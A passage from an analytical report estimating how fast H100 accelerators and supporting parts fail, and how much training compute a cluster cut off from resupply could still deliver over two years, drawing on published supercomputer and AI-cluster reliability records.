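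Meta's newer job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or 0.105 per accelerator-year with eight accelerators per server. HBM and faulty accelerators caused 30 percent of these interruptions, so the calculation that gives 9 percent for Llama 3 gives about 3 percent here. However, Salpekar and colleagues also report that a job on 100,000 accelerators would fail every 18 minutes, which is 0.29 failures per accelerator-year. If HBM and faulty accelerators caused the same share of those failures, the result would again be 9 percent. Nine percent is therefore a reasonable upper case for a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3, but nobody measured it as a rate of permanent loss.

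### Titan's accelerators

The largest public record of accelerator lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X accelerators, one in each node (a single computer within the machine). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 accelerator-years of operation. The data identify each accelerator by serial number and record where it was installed, how long it ran, and whether it had a double-bit error or an off-the-bus failure. A double-bit error is a fault that the memory detects but can't correct. In an off-the-bus failure, the node loses contact with the accelerator.

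Most of the accelerators had not failed by the time they left service, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Survival analysis handles this by estimating the share still working at each age *t*:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d₁*/*n₁*) × (1 − *d₂*/*n₂*) × …

The product has one factor for each age up to *t* at which accelerators failed. In each factor, *d* is the number of accelerators that failed at that age and *n* is the number still in service just before that age. An accelerator that leaves service without failing counts in *n* until it leaves.

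*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data on the 19,319 accelerators that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) had either an off-the-bus failure or a double-bit error. Off-the-bus failures were most common when accelerators were about 3.5 years old. Double-bit errors peaked near that age and again later, which could mean that they had two separate causes.

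Survival curves in *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of the same data, show that position also mattered, with accelerators in the top section of a cabinet failing sooner than those at the bottom. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Nvidia identified heat as the main contributor.

Titan's failure rate was far from constant. In the first two years, accelerators caused about one failure a week, or 0.3 percent of the stock per year. Failures began to increase in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. Over a full year, that would be

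12 × 365 / 18,688 ≈ 23 percent.

The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card rather than in the chip. Min and colleagues link both types of failure to faulty resistors. Oak Ridge could not easily repair the cards, so it replaced whole accelerator modules. Nvidia no longer made the K20X, but Oak Ridge and its suppliers found or manufactured enough modules to replace 9,500 by July 2017. Nvidia's model used age, location and heat to predict which modules would fail next, with more than 90 percent accuracy.

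Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for 11 hours between failures with only old accelerators and 57 hours with only replacements. Oak Ridge changed its scheduling software to give large jobs more of the new accelerators. An isolated holder could also reserve its most reliable accelerators for training, but it would have no new ones to add.

Over its whole life, Titan had 4,220 accelerator failures in a little over 100,000 accelerator-years, or about 4 percent a year. That average would have been a poor guide for anyone planning two years ahead, because a stock of new accelerators would have had almost no losses over that time, while a large share could have failed if the two years began in 2016. An H100 that entered service in 2023 is now about as old as Titan's accelerators were when failures peaked. Nothing suggests that the H100 has the same defect, but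 any defect common to a whole stock would also limit salvage, because the spare parts would have it too.

### The same chip at another site

Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, used 4,228 K20X accelerators, most of them from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that the operators replaced 123 of them in more than eight years, or about 0.4 percent a year. Nearly a third of the accelerator faults required a replacement, and rebooting the node fixed the rest.

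Bode and colleagues don't explain why Blue Waters did so much better than Titan. Both were Cray machines with similar cabinets, so the type of chip and the basic cooling design can't account for the difference. The workload or local temperatures at Blue Waters may have been easier on the hardware. Its accelerator failures increased only modestly in later years. They stayed about the same after 2020, even though researchers began using the accelerators much less, and Bode and colleagues attribute the increase to age rather than load.

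These results don't carry over directly to the H100, since the K20X had 6 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Frontier, a newer supercomputer at Oak Ridge, is a closer match. It has 37,632 AMD accelerators with HBM, each drawing up to 560 watts. Hagerty, Warner and Webb, in *Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, describe 1.9 million tests on its nodes over the six months to April 2024. Leaving out failures from a suspected software bug, 99 of the 9,408 nodes failed at least one test. If each had one bad accelerator, the annual rate would be

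99 × 2 / 37,632 ≈ 0.5 percent.

This is probably too low, because the tests did not count faults that shut down a node completely, such as power failures. On the other hand, some of the 99 nodes may have had a fault elsewhere.

Hagerty and colleagues also tried lowering the accelerators' power limit from 560 to 500 watts, but this did not substantially reduce failures in large jobs. The experiment was too short to show any effect on how long the accelerators last, so it doesn't contradict the evidence from Titan that heat shortens their lifetimes.

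### Servers that fail every month

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, saying that 2 to 5 percent of nodes have hardware failures each month. The original source appears to be *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), which describes a cluster called Vela. Each Vela node is a whole server with eight accelerators. On average, about 2 percent of the servers crashed each month over two years, and the worst case was 5 percent.

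If each crash meant the loss of one accelerator, the annual rate would be

0.02 × 12 / 8 = 3 percent.

At the worst monthly rate, the loss would be 7.5 percent. The true loss could be lower, because a leading cause of the crashes was failure of the baseboard, which holds all eight accelerators, and a broken baseboard may leave them all intact. It could also be higher, because IBM's count doesn't include accelerators that failed without crashing the server.

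IBM's staff replaced faulty memory modules themselves, but they usually needed the vendor to repair or replace a server with a broken baseboard or NVLink system. IBM kept about 10 percent of its servers in reserve and replenished the reserve as it was used. At IBM's average rate, a cluster of 128 servers would have about 31 crashes a year. An isolated holder could limit its losses by salvaging working accelerators from servers with dead baseboards. If baseboards failed most often, the holder would lose complete servers faster than accelerators.

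Meta's two research clusters don't provide an annual replacement rate, because Kokolis and colleagues published only the threefold difference between them.

### Do AI chips last two years or six?

Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to ten, mainly because some people count how long the chips work and others count how long they are worth running. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar (2025) argues that their useful life is one to three years, although companies spread the cost over five or six. Kshirsagar directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University and is mainly concerned with competition between AI companies. The paper cites both obsolescence and physical wear, but its only evidence on wear is an unnamed Google architect's claim that GPUs that are busy 60 to 70 percent of the time survive for one or two years, and three at most.

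The architect's estimate is hard to reconcile with the operating records. If half of all accelerators died within two years, the annual loss rate would be about 29 percent. Even if every accelerator fault that interrupted Llama 3's training had destroyed an accelerator, the annual rate would have been only 11 percent. At IBM's average crash rate, 100 servers with 800 accelerators would crash about 48 times in two years, whereas the architect's estimate implies that about 400 of those accelerators would die. Titan did lose accelerators at such a high rate for a while, but they had a defect and had already worked for several years.

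The evidence for a long life is also thin. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, says GPUs shipped six years ago are still running at full utilisation. This shows that some GPUs last that long, but not how many have failed. Tim DeStefano, a researcher at Georgetown University, estimates that AI chips may physically last five to ten years but make economic sense for only three to five.

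Most of the dispute over chip lifespans is about money. Nvidia told critics that people buy older chips for lighter work. Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) that there are too few such buyers. By then, the price of renting an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10, and an A100 rented for $1.35. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a company with a limited power supply can earn more by replacing its old ones.

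All of this can be true even if no chip ever breaks. A holder who can't buy newer chips has no better use for the power, and the electricity costs little compared with the value of the chip. An H100's share of its server's maximum draw is about 1.3 kilowatts, or 13 cents an hour before cooling if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs remain useful for the largest training runs. It counted the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last top-ten model, by training compute, that was trained on it. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Epoch AI left out any design used for such a model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again.

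These figures describe how long a design stays competitive, not how long an individual chip lasts. A company may have bought its chips two years after their release, or replaced many of them during that time. Still, the figures are some evidence against Bader's estimate that a chip is useful for training for only 18 to 24 months. A chip no longer used in the largest runs can also still train the same model it trained before, at the same speed.

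### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so independent firms do it. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen small companies offered such repairs, and that their own work was mostly on H100s and A100s (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, republished by BNN Bloomberg, July 2025). One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it began taking AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and can test the chips under realistic conditions in a room that holds 256 servers. The other repairs up to 200 a month.

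The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per repair ($1,400 to $2,800), and the smaller one charges about 10 percent of the chip's original price. Their services include software tests, fan repairs, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. An H100 costs roughly $30,000, so a successful repair is much cheaper than a new chip. The growth of these firms suggests that repair is workable for at least some faults, although Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

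Together the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year, about 2 percent of the 466,000 smuggled accelerators implied by Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025. This comparison is rough, because the firms also repair A100s that entered China legally before the ban, and they may not be working at full capacity. If the other companies are similar in size, total repair capacity could be several times higher.

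Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If that is the average, 20 to 50 percent of chips would need repair each year, far more than any of the replacement records suggest. Repairers mostly see chips that have broken, so they may underestimate how long the others last. A repair can also be as simple as a new fan, so the estimate is compatible with a low rate of permanent loss. Reuters doesn't report what share of chips the repair firms save.

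Whether a repair is possible often depends on who makes the broken part.

| Failed part | Where a replacement could come from |
|---|---|
| Fans, power supplies, drives, ordinary memory, cables | General suppliers |
| Small components on the accelerator's circuit board | Often general suppliers, but the work takes specialists |
| Baseboard that holds eight accelerators | A new baseboard or a salvaged one |
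| NVLink switch chip | New Nvidia hardware or salvage |
| Accelerator's processor | A new accelerator or a salvaged one |
| HBM that has run out of spare rows | A new accelerator or a salvaged one |

Titan's failed resistors belong in the second row of the table. The parts cost almost nothing, but Oak Ridge replaced whole modules because they were too difficult to repair. Repair firms in Shenzhen might have saved some of those cards. Someone holding chips in China could probably keep using these firms after imports stopped, and a state could hire their staff. A small group elsewhere would have to write off cards with the same faults.

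Misdiagnosis can also lead a holder to discard working parts. Kokolis and colleagues list stray radiation and electrical noise from heat as possible causes of memory errors in accelerators, alongside defective or worn HBM. Of these, only defective or worn HBM would justify replacing the accelerator. On Blue Waters, technicians at first replaced every main processor that seemed to have failed, but later tests showed that most of the removed parts still worked. Of 1,525 processor faults, only 140 were failed processors. A holder with no spares would have a strong reason to retest suspect parts before discarding them.

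### Low, middle and high loss rates

Nobody has published the rate at which H100s fail permanently in a cluster without resupply. The rates of 1, 3 and 9 percent are assumptions chosen to span the evidence.

| Annual loss rate *r* | First-year losses among 1,024 accelerators | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (low) | about 10 | Blue Waters, Frontier, Titan's first two years |
| 3% (middle) | about 31 | IBM's server crashes, Meta's newer training job |
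| 9% (high) | about 92 | every accelerator and HBM interruption in Llama 3's training counted as a loss |

The records behind the low rate all show 0.5 percent or less. Setting the rate at 1 percent allows for faults that Frontier's tests missed and for the heavier load of constant training. This rate applies to a holder with fairly new servers, good cooling, skilled staff and access to a repair firm.

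The middle rate has the most support, though all of it is indirect. IBM's crashes and Meta's newer interruptions both convert to about 3 percent, and Titan's lifetime average was only slightly higher. But the IBM figure assumes one lost accelerator per crash, and the Meta figure assumes that the number of faults that stopped training was about the same as the number of accelerators that died. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

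The high rate is more suitable when the chips are used and their history is uncertain, cooling is poor, or the holder can't repair anything. It is too high for Llama 3's own cluster if resets fixed many of the faults. A defect like Titan's could push losses well above 9 percent for a year or more, so the high rate is not a worst case.

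## A two-year projection for a stock cut off from resupply

A cluster of 16,384 H100s that lost 3 percent of its accelerators a year would still have 94 percent of them after two years. It would probably lose more computing to slow restarts than to dead chips. Both results come from an original calculation based on published failure rates. No operator has tested them on an isolated cluster.

The model starts with 2,048 working servers of eight accelerators each on one network, the same size as Meta's Llama 3 run. No new parts arrive. Every accelerator has the same chance of dying at any moment, regardless of its age or what happens to the others. The cluster's useful output, as a share of what an undamaged and never interrupted cluster would produce, is

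(computing the surviving accelerators can deliver) × (share of time the job is running) / (1 + *L*),

where *L* is the time spent on checkpoints and repeated work per hour of useful training.

### How many accelerators and servers survive

The annual loss rate *r* applies only to accelerators that still work, so the share alive after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), or exp(−2*r*) after two years. A server stays complete only if all eight of its accelerators survive, which has a probability of

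exp(−2*r*)⁸ = exp(−16*r*).

An accelerator that dies late has already done most of its work. Averaging the surviving share over the two years gives the computing delivered, compared with an undamaged stock:

(1 − exp(−2*r*)) / (2*r*).

For a holder who discards every server with a dead accelerator, 16*r* replaces 2*r* in this formula.

| Annual loss rate | Accelerators alive after two years | Servers still complete without salvage | Computing delivered without salvage | Computing delivered with full salvage |
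|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 85% | 92% | 99% |
| 3% | 94% | 62% | 79% | 97% |
| 9% | 84% | 24% | 53% | 92% |

The middle rate, 3 percent a year, is roughly consistent with the operating records. At Llama 3's rate, accelerator faults would stop the job about 3,600 times in two years. The cluster would lose about 950 accelerators in that time, so roughly one fault in four would be permanent. On Blue Waters, the share was similar, with nearly a third of accelerator faults requiring a replacement.

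Salvage makes such a difference because most accelerators in broken servers are healthy. At the middle rate, 781 servers would be incomplete after two years, but they would hold about 5,300 working accelerators and only 950 dead ones. Stripping 119 of these servers would provide enough accelerators to complete the rest. Technicians would have to move about 835 accelerators, or just over one a day. At the high rate, they would have to move about three a day. A trained team could manage this, though Imbue's experience suggests that some moves would loosen cables and cause new faults.

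Full salvage also assumes that accelerators run out first, but the number of complete servers depends on the scarcest essential part. IBM's servers crashed at a rate of about 24 percent a year, and baseboard failures were a leading cause. If half of those crashes destroyed a baseboard, only 79 percent of the baseboards would survive two years. Over those two years, the cluster would deliver 89 percent of its full computing capacity instead of 97 percent, and some working accelerators would have no baseboard.

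### Running servers with dead accelerators

A holder could also leave the accelerators where they are and train on incomplete servers. Ordinary software can't easily do this, because tensor parallelism divides each layer equally among all the accelerators in a server. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) presents software that divides each layer among the remaining accelerators. It also gives a copy of the model that uses an incomplete server less text per step, so that the other copies don't have to wait for it.

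One weak server would still slow the other 15 in its copy of the model, so the software groups damaged servers into the same copies. At the middle loss rate, 99 percent of servers would have no more than two dead accelerators after two years, so this grouping would recover most of the lost capacity. In a server that had lost one accelerator, the other seven would each need about a seventh more memory for the model, which would fit easily in an H100 with Meta's settings. However, a layer's matrices don't divide as evenly by seven as by eight, so the speed would probably fall by slightly more than an eighth.

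In tests of a prototype, the extra communication slowed healthy copies by less than 1 percent. Arfeen and colleagues then simulated larger clusters and found an overall loss of about 3 percent, even when many accelerators had failed. Giving extra power to the remaining accelerators in a damaged group could reduce the loss to below 1 percent, but that requires racks with stronger power supplies and cooling.

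This software matters most for rack-scale systems. If a job divides each layer among 64 accelerators, a single failure can idle all 64. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that when 0.1 percent of accelerators are out of service, between 6 and nearly 10 percent of such a cluster can sit idle. At the middle loss rate, a rack of 72 has a 1 percent chance of keeping all its accelerators for two years, but a 97 percent chance of keeping at least 64. A holder who used only 64 from the start would therefore have eight spares installed. This calculation assumes that the rack's shared NVLink and cooling systems keep working.

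### Time lost to checkpoints

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* provides a formula for the time lost to checkpoints. Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes *c* hours and the operator saves one after every *t* hours of training. Saving then costs *c*/*t* hours per hour of training. If there are *g* accelerators and each one stops the job *λ* times per hour, the whole cluster stops *gλ* times per hour. Each stop destroys half an interval of work on average, or *t*/2. The total is

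*L*(*t*) = *c*/*t* + *gλt*/2.

Saving more often increases the cost of checkpoints but reduces the work lost in each interruption. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−*c*/*t*² + *gλ*/2 = 0, which gives *t* = √(2*c*/(*gλ*)) and *L* = √(2*cgλ*).

For Llama 3, Epoch AI counted three 4-byte numbers per parameter, so a checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, which makes *c* about 2.4 seconds. Interruptions came every 183 minutes on average. The best interval is then about four minutes, and

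*L* = √(2 × 2.43 seconds / 183 minutes) ≈ 2.1 percent.

If each checkpoint took five minutes to save, the best interval would be 43 minutes and the loss would be much greater:

*L* = √(2 × 5 / 183) ≈ 23 percent.

A run that needed 100 days of training would take about 123 days, even if every restart were instant. Storage that writes 16 gigabytes per second, less than a hundredth of Meta's speed, would cause this delay. Some operators have lost even more time to checkpoints. Borrill cites checkpoints to remote storage that took 30 to 40 minutes every three hours, and estimates that checkpoints have consumed 12 to 43 percent of training time.

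An isolated holder could avoid most of this loss without buying fast storage. Each server can keep copies of its part of the checkpoint in other servers' memory. Google DeepMind described a similar method for its Gemini models. Epoch AI calculates that sending four 4-gigabyte copies over a 400-gigabit link takes 0.32 seconds. If a server's eight accelerators shared one such link, the transfer would take about 2.6 seconds, almost the same as with Meta's storage. A power cut would erase all the copies, so the holder would still need to save an occasional checkpoint to disk.

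### Time lost to restarts

After an interruption, the operator has to find the fault, replace or exclude the bad server, and reload the model. If a job runs for an average of *M* hours between interruptions and recovery takes *R* hours, the job is running *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the time. The table uses one interruption every three hours, close to the rate during Llama 3's training, and combines recovery time with the checkpoint loss.

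| Recovery time | Share of time the job is running | Useful share with 2.4-second checkpoints | Useful share with 5-minute checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 49% | 41% |

Reloading the model takes much of this time. Epoch AI estimates about five minutes for Llama 3, assuming that each of the 128 copies reads the whole checkpoint from storage. With storage that reads at 16 gigabytes per second, the same method would take almost 11 hours. The holder would instead have to load one copy from storage, which would take about five minutes, and pass it to the others over the network.

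Finding the fault can take even longer, as it did in *SIGMA*'s early manual restarts. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a Huawei paper on network design, assumes 75 minutes to repair a network fault, based on company statistics. Huawei's monitoring tools can locate such a fault within 10 minutes and move the job to other machines within another three. A recovery time of 30 minutes is therefore reasonable for a competent team that has automated part of the work, while three hours is typical of manual restarts.

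Based on the newer records, a cluster of this size would be interrupted once every two to eight hours. The job would run 80 to 94 percent of the time if each recovery took 30 minutes, but only 40 to 73 percent if each took three hours.

### Spare links, switches and power supplies

The parts counts below come from NVIDIA's full-bandwidth design. If parts fail independently at a steady rate, the number of failures in two years follows a Poisson distribution. For an expected number *m*, the typical variation is √*m*, and a stock of about

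*m* + 2.33√*m*

spares has a 99 percent chance of being large enough. For small numbers, it is better to calculate the distribution exactly. The assumption of a steady rate is reasonable for links, since An and colleagues found that DeepSeek's link failures occurred at random throughout a year of records.

| Part | Number installed | Annual failure rate | Expected failures in two years | Spares needed |
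|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links, at Alibaba's rate | 49,152 | 0.7% | 670 | 730 |
| Transceivers, at Meta's rate | 98,304 | 1.6% | 3,130 | 3,260 |
| Switches, at Alibaba's rate | 1,280 | 0.6% | 16 | 26 |
| Power supplies, assumed rate | 12,288 | 1–4% | 250–980 | 280–1,060 |

The estimates for links and transceivers overlap, because a broken transceiver also breaks its link. The higher estimate uses newer data from Meta, whose 400-gigabit transceivers fail about once every 550,000 hours, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). That rate is 18 times the industry projection reproduced by Borrill, which would imply only about 170 failures over the two years. The choice of source therefore changes the required stock far more than random variation does.

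Huawei's figures are closer to Meta's for optical parts. *UB-Mesh* estimates that a conventional network for about 8,000 accelerators has 574 optical failures, 45 switch failures and 14 electrical cable failures a year. Scaled to 16,384 accelerators over two years, those rates give about 2,300 optical failures and 180 switch failures. The switch estimate is eleven times the one based on Alibaba's rate. It may be too high, because Huawei was comparing a conventional network with its own design, which uses far fewer switches and optical parts. A cautious holder would want about 210 spare switches instead of 26.

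Copper cables could reduce the need for spare transceivers. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on surviving network faults, confirms that optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables. But copper can carry signals at these speeds for only a few metres, so it would suit links within a rack or between neighbouring racks. The paper also cites figures from Alibaba, which attributed 15.8 percent of its training failures to the network. Network cards caused more of these network failures than optical parts, so the holder would also need some spare cards.

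Even 3,260 transceivers would be a small order for an industry that ships millions a year. A holder without spares could also reuse transceivers from links that dead accelerators no longer need. At the middle rate, the cluster would lose 3 percent of its accelerators a year but only 1.6 percent of its transceivers, so the network would shrink no faster than the number of accelerators. If only 1 percent of accelerators died each year, they would free too few transceivers to replace the failed ones, but the cluster would lose little capacity.

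The power-supply rates are assumptions. The few power-supply interruptions in Meta's run scale to about 40 in two years, but this count excludes supplies that failed without stopping a server. Makers' figures for such parts can be too optimistic. In a 2007 study of about 100,000 disk drives, Schroeder and Gibson found that operators typically replaced more than 1 percent a year, and often 2 to 4 percent, although the data sheets implied at most 0.88 percent.

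Because each server has two more power supplies than it needs, the cluster starts with about 4,100 extra. Even at a failure rate of 4 percent, it could run for two years without spares if technicians moved power supplies between servers. The cluster would gradually lose its protection against a power feed failure, but it would lose little computing capacity.

### Spare servers

Operators with access to repairs can manage with very few spare servers because replacements keep arriving. Epoch AI gives the example of a million accelerators with 20 server failures an hour. If every failed server takes a day to replace, 20 × 24 = 480 spares are enough, less than half a percent of the total.

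*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) models this in more detail by simulating a cluster failure by failure. Its example is a 256-day job on 4,096 servers with 16 on standby. By default, 15 percent of the servers have a lasting defect that adds failures at five times the normal rate. Automated repair takes two hours on average, and manual repair takes two days. Automated repairs leave the defect in place 40 percent of the time and manual repairs 20 percent, but the server returns to service anyway.

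Pattabiraman and colleagues varied settings including failure rates, repair times, repair success and the number of spares. Only two settings noticeably changed how long training took. The time needed to restart the job mattered most, followed by the time needed to take a spare server from another job. They conclude that 32 additional servers are enough, but they recommend a total of 4,160, which is 64 more than the job needs.

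Pattabiraman and colleagues use hypothetical inputs, and their simulated cluster fails very often. The default settings imply 0.0175 failures per server per day, more than four times Llama 3's rate. The job would stop about every 20 minutes and take 20 minutes to recover, so recovery time unsurprisingly dominated the results. They also explain that repair success mattered little because repairs were quick and the cluster had plenty of spares.

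An isolated holder would soon lose that advantage. At the middle loss rate, a cluster with 16,384 accelerators loses 1.3 a day. If each loss took a whole server out of use, 32 spare servers would last 24 days. If every accelerator in those spares could be used as an individual replacement, they would provide 256 replacements and last a little over six months. After that, the cluster would have to shrink.

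The holder would also have to decide whether to keep using unreliable servers. In the *AIReSim* example, removing every defective server would cut capacity by 15 percent but roughly halve the number of interruptions. If the job had been stopping every three hours, removing them would lower total output by about 8 percent with a 30-minute recovery, but raise it by about 14 percent with a three-hour recovery. A holder whose job recovers slowly would therefore gain by giving up hardware that still works. The decision is easier if a few servers cause most of the trouble, as on Meta's research clusters, where these "lemons" made up only about 1 percent of servers.

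### Testing the assumptions

The base case uses the middle loss rate, full salvage, 2.4-second checkpoints and 30-minute recovery. The cluster delivers 81 percent of its ideal output, or about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations at Meta's training speed. That is nearly nine times the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. Each row of the table changes only the assumption listed.

| Assumption | Useful output, as a share of the ideal |
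|---|---|
| Base case | 81% |
| Loss rate of 1% | 83% |
| Loss rate of 9% | 77% |
| No salvage | 67% |
| No salvage and a loss rate of 9% | 44% |
| 5-minute checkpoints | 67% |
| 5-minute recovery | 92% |
| 3-hour recovery | 48% |
| Common defect in the second year | 78% |
| Loss rate that doubles every year | 80% |
| Accident that destroys a quarter of the stock after one year | 71% |
| Loss of skilled staff (3-hour recovery and no salvage) | 39% |
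| Stock one-tenth the size | 95% |

Recovery time affects output most. Increasing it from five minutes to three hours cuts output nearly in half, whereas going from the lowest loss rate to the highest reduces output by only 6 percentage points if the holder can salvage parts. Salvage has the second-largest effect, and it matters much more when the loss rate is high. For a two-year run, how well the operators can handle failures is therefore more important than uncertainty about how long H100s last.

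**Common defects.** A manufacturing fault can affect a whole batch of parts. IBM once warned customers about early failures in one model of server power supply, but only in units made in July or August 2008. A smuggler who bought thousands of servers in one order could easily receive parts from a single bad batch. The table assumes that accelerators fail at a rate of 3 percent in the first year and 23 percent, Titan's peak rate, in the second, so about 77 percent would survive. If the defect appeared on the first day, only 63 percent would survive, and output would fall to about 67 percent.

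The loss rate may also rise gradually as the accelerators age. Suppose it starts at 3 percent a year and doubles every year, reaching 12 percent by the end of the second year. The cluster would then keep 88 percent of its accelerators instead of 94 percent, but because most of the extra losses come late, they would reduce the total computing done over the two years only slightly. Poor maintenance could make the increase steeper. CERN (2024), the European particle physics laboratory, found that failures were clearly increasing in one type of its power supplies, and blamed ageing, the quality of a component, poor cooling and a lack of preventive maintenance.

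Accidents such as overheating or a power surge can damage many parts at once. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, lists power outages and cooling failures among the causes of unstable training, and notes that a hot server room can lead to memory and NVLink errors. An accident that destroys a quarter of the accelerators reduces the remaining output by a quarter, so an early accident is much worse than a late one. If the damage is temporary, only the output from the downtime is lost. A month without power would reduce two years of output by 4 percent.

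An accident that damages many parts at once could also make the estimate of spare parts too low. The Poisson formula treats failures as independent, but a power surge could destroy more power supplies in a second than the formula predicts for a year. Keeping spares in another building would protect them, and keeping checkpoints there would preserve the training run's progress. Epoch AI leaves fires, earthquakes and power outages out of its calculation, but regards them as the main remaining danger once copies in memory protect against ordinary failures.

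**Losing the engineers who know the system** would make restarts take longer and might end salvage. Some faults could also persist for weeks. Salpekar and colleagues report that each investigation of the invalid numbers and silent errors in Meta's newer job took several hours to several days. A less skilled team might never find the faulty servers, and would then either accept repeated interruptions or discard healthy servers by mistake. The table's 39 percent could therefore be too high for a team that loses all its experts, though it could be too low if the team automates restarts before they leave.

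A smaller cluster, with 1,638 accelerators in about 205 servers, would lose the same share of its accelerators on average as the larger one, but would stop only about once every 30 hours. Even with three-hour recoveries, it would run 91 percent of the time. In the base case it could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, just enough to train Llama 3 405B. This advantage depends on the interruption rate. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on making training survive interruptions, cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 accelerators, which is a higher failure rate than the newer records suggest. At that rate, the smaller cluster would stop about every five hours and, with three-hour recoveries, run only 62 percent of the time.

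A small stock also needs proportionally more spares, because its failures can exceed the average by a larger percentage. Its network would have about 78 switches and need four spares, or 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the large cluster at the same failure rate. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the K2 language model's developers kept four spare servers for the 60 in use, or 7 percent, and had hardware trouble almost every week. Averages are a poor guide for an owner of just two servers. At the middle failure rate, the chance that all 16 accelerators survive two years is 38 percent.

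### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out parts that slow down without failing, which Ferrero and colleagues call "gray failures". *TrainMover* cites evidence that network problems slow 40 to 50 percent of large training jobs, by 15 to 35 percent on average. If that applied here, the cluster would lose roughly another tenth of its output, more than it loses to dead accelerators in the base case. Good monitoring would recover some of this, which is another reason staff matter.

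The projection also counts its two years from when the cluster is ready. If assembly and testing took three months of a two-year pause, the holder would lose an eighth of the available time, which would remove about four times as much computing as the middle loss rate does. Someone whose cluster was already running when supplies stopped would avoid this delay and would already have removed many of the parts that fail early.

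Some simplifications make the results too pessimistic. The model keeps the interruption rate constant even though a shrinking cluster has fewer parts to fail, and it leaves out repair shops that might save some of the dead accelerators. It also assumes that the holder trains one model at a time on the whole cluster. If a team that recovers slowly from faults split the cluster into several independent jobs, each fault would stop only one of them. Low-communication training could similarly help with a single large model.

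The calculation counts operations, which alone do not determine the quality of the resulting model. A team could use all 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations and achieve little if it spent months on failed experiments. Better training methods could achieve more with fewer operations, and those methods may improve during the two years even though the hardware does not.
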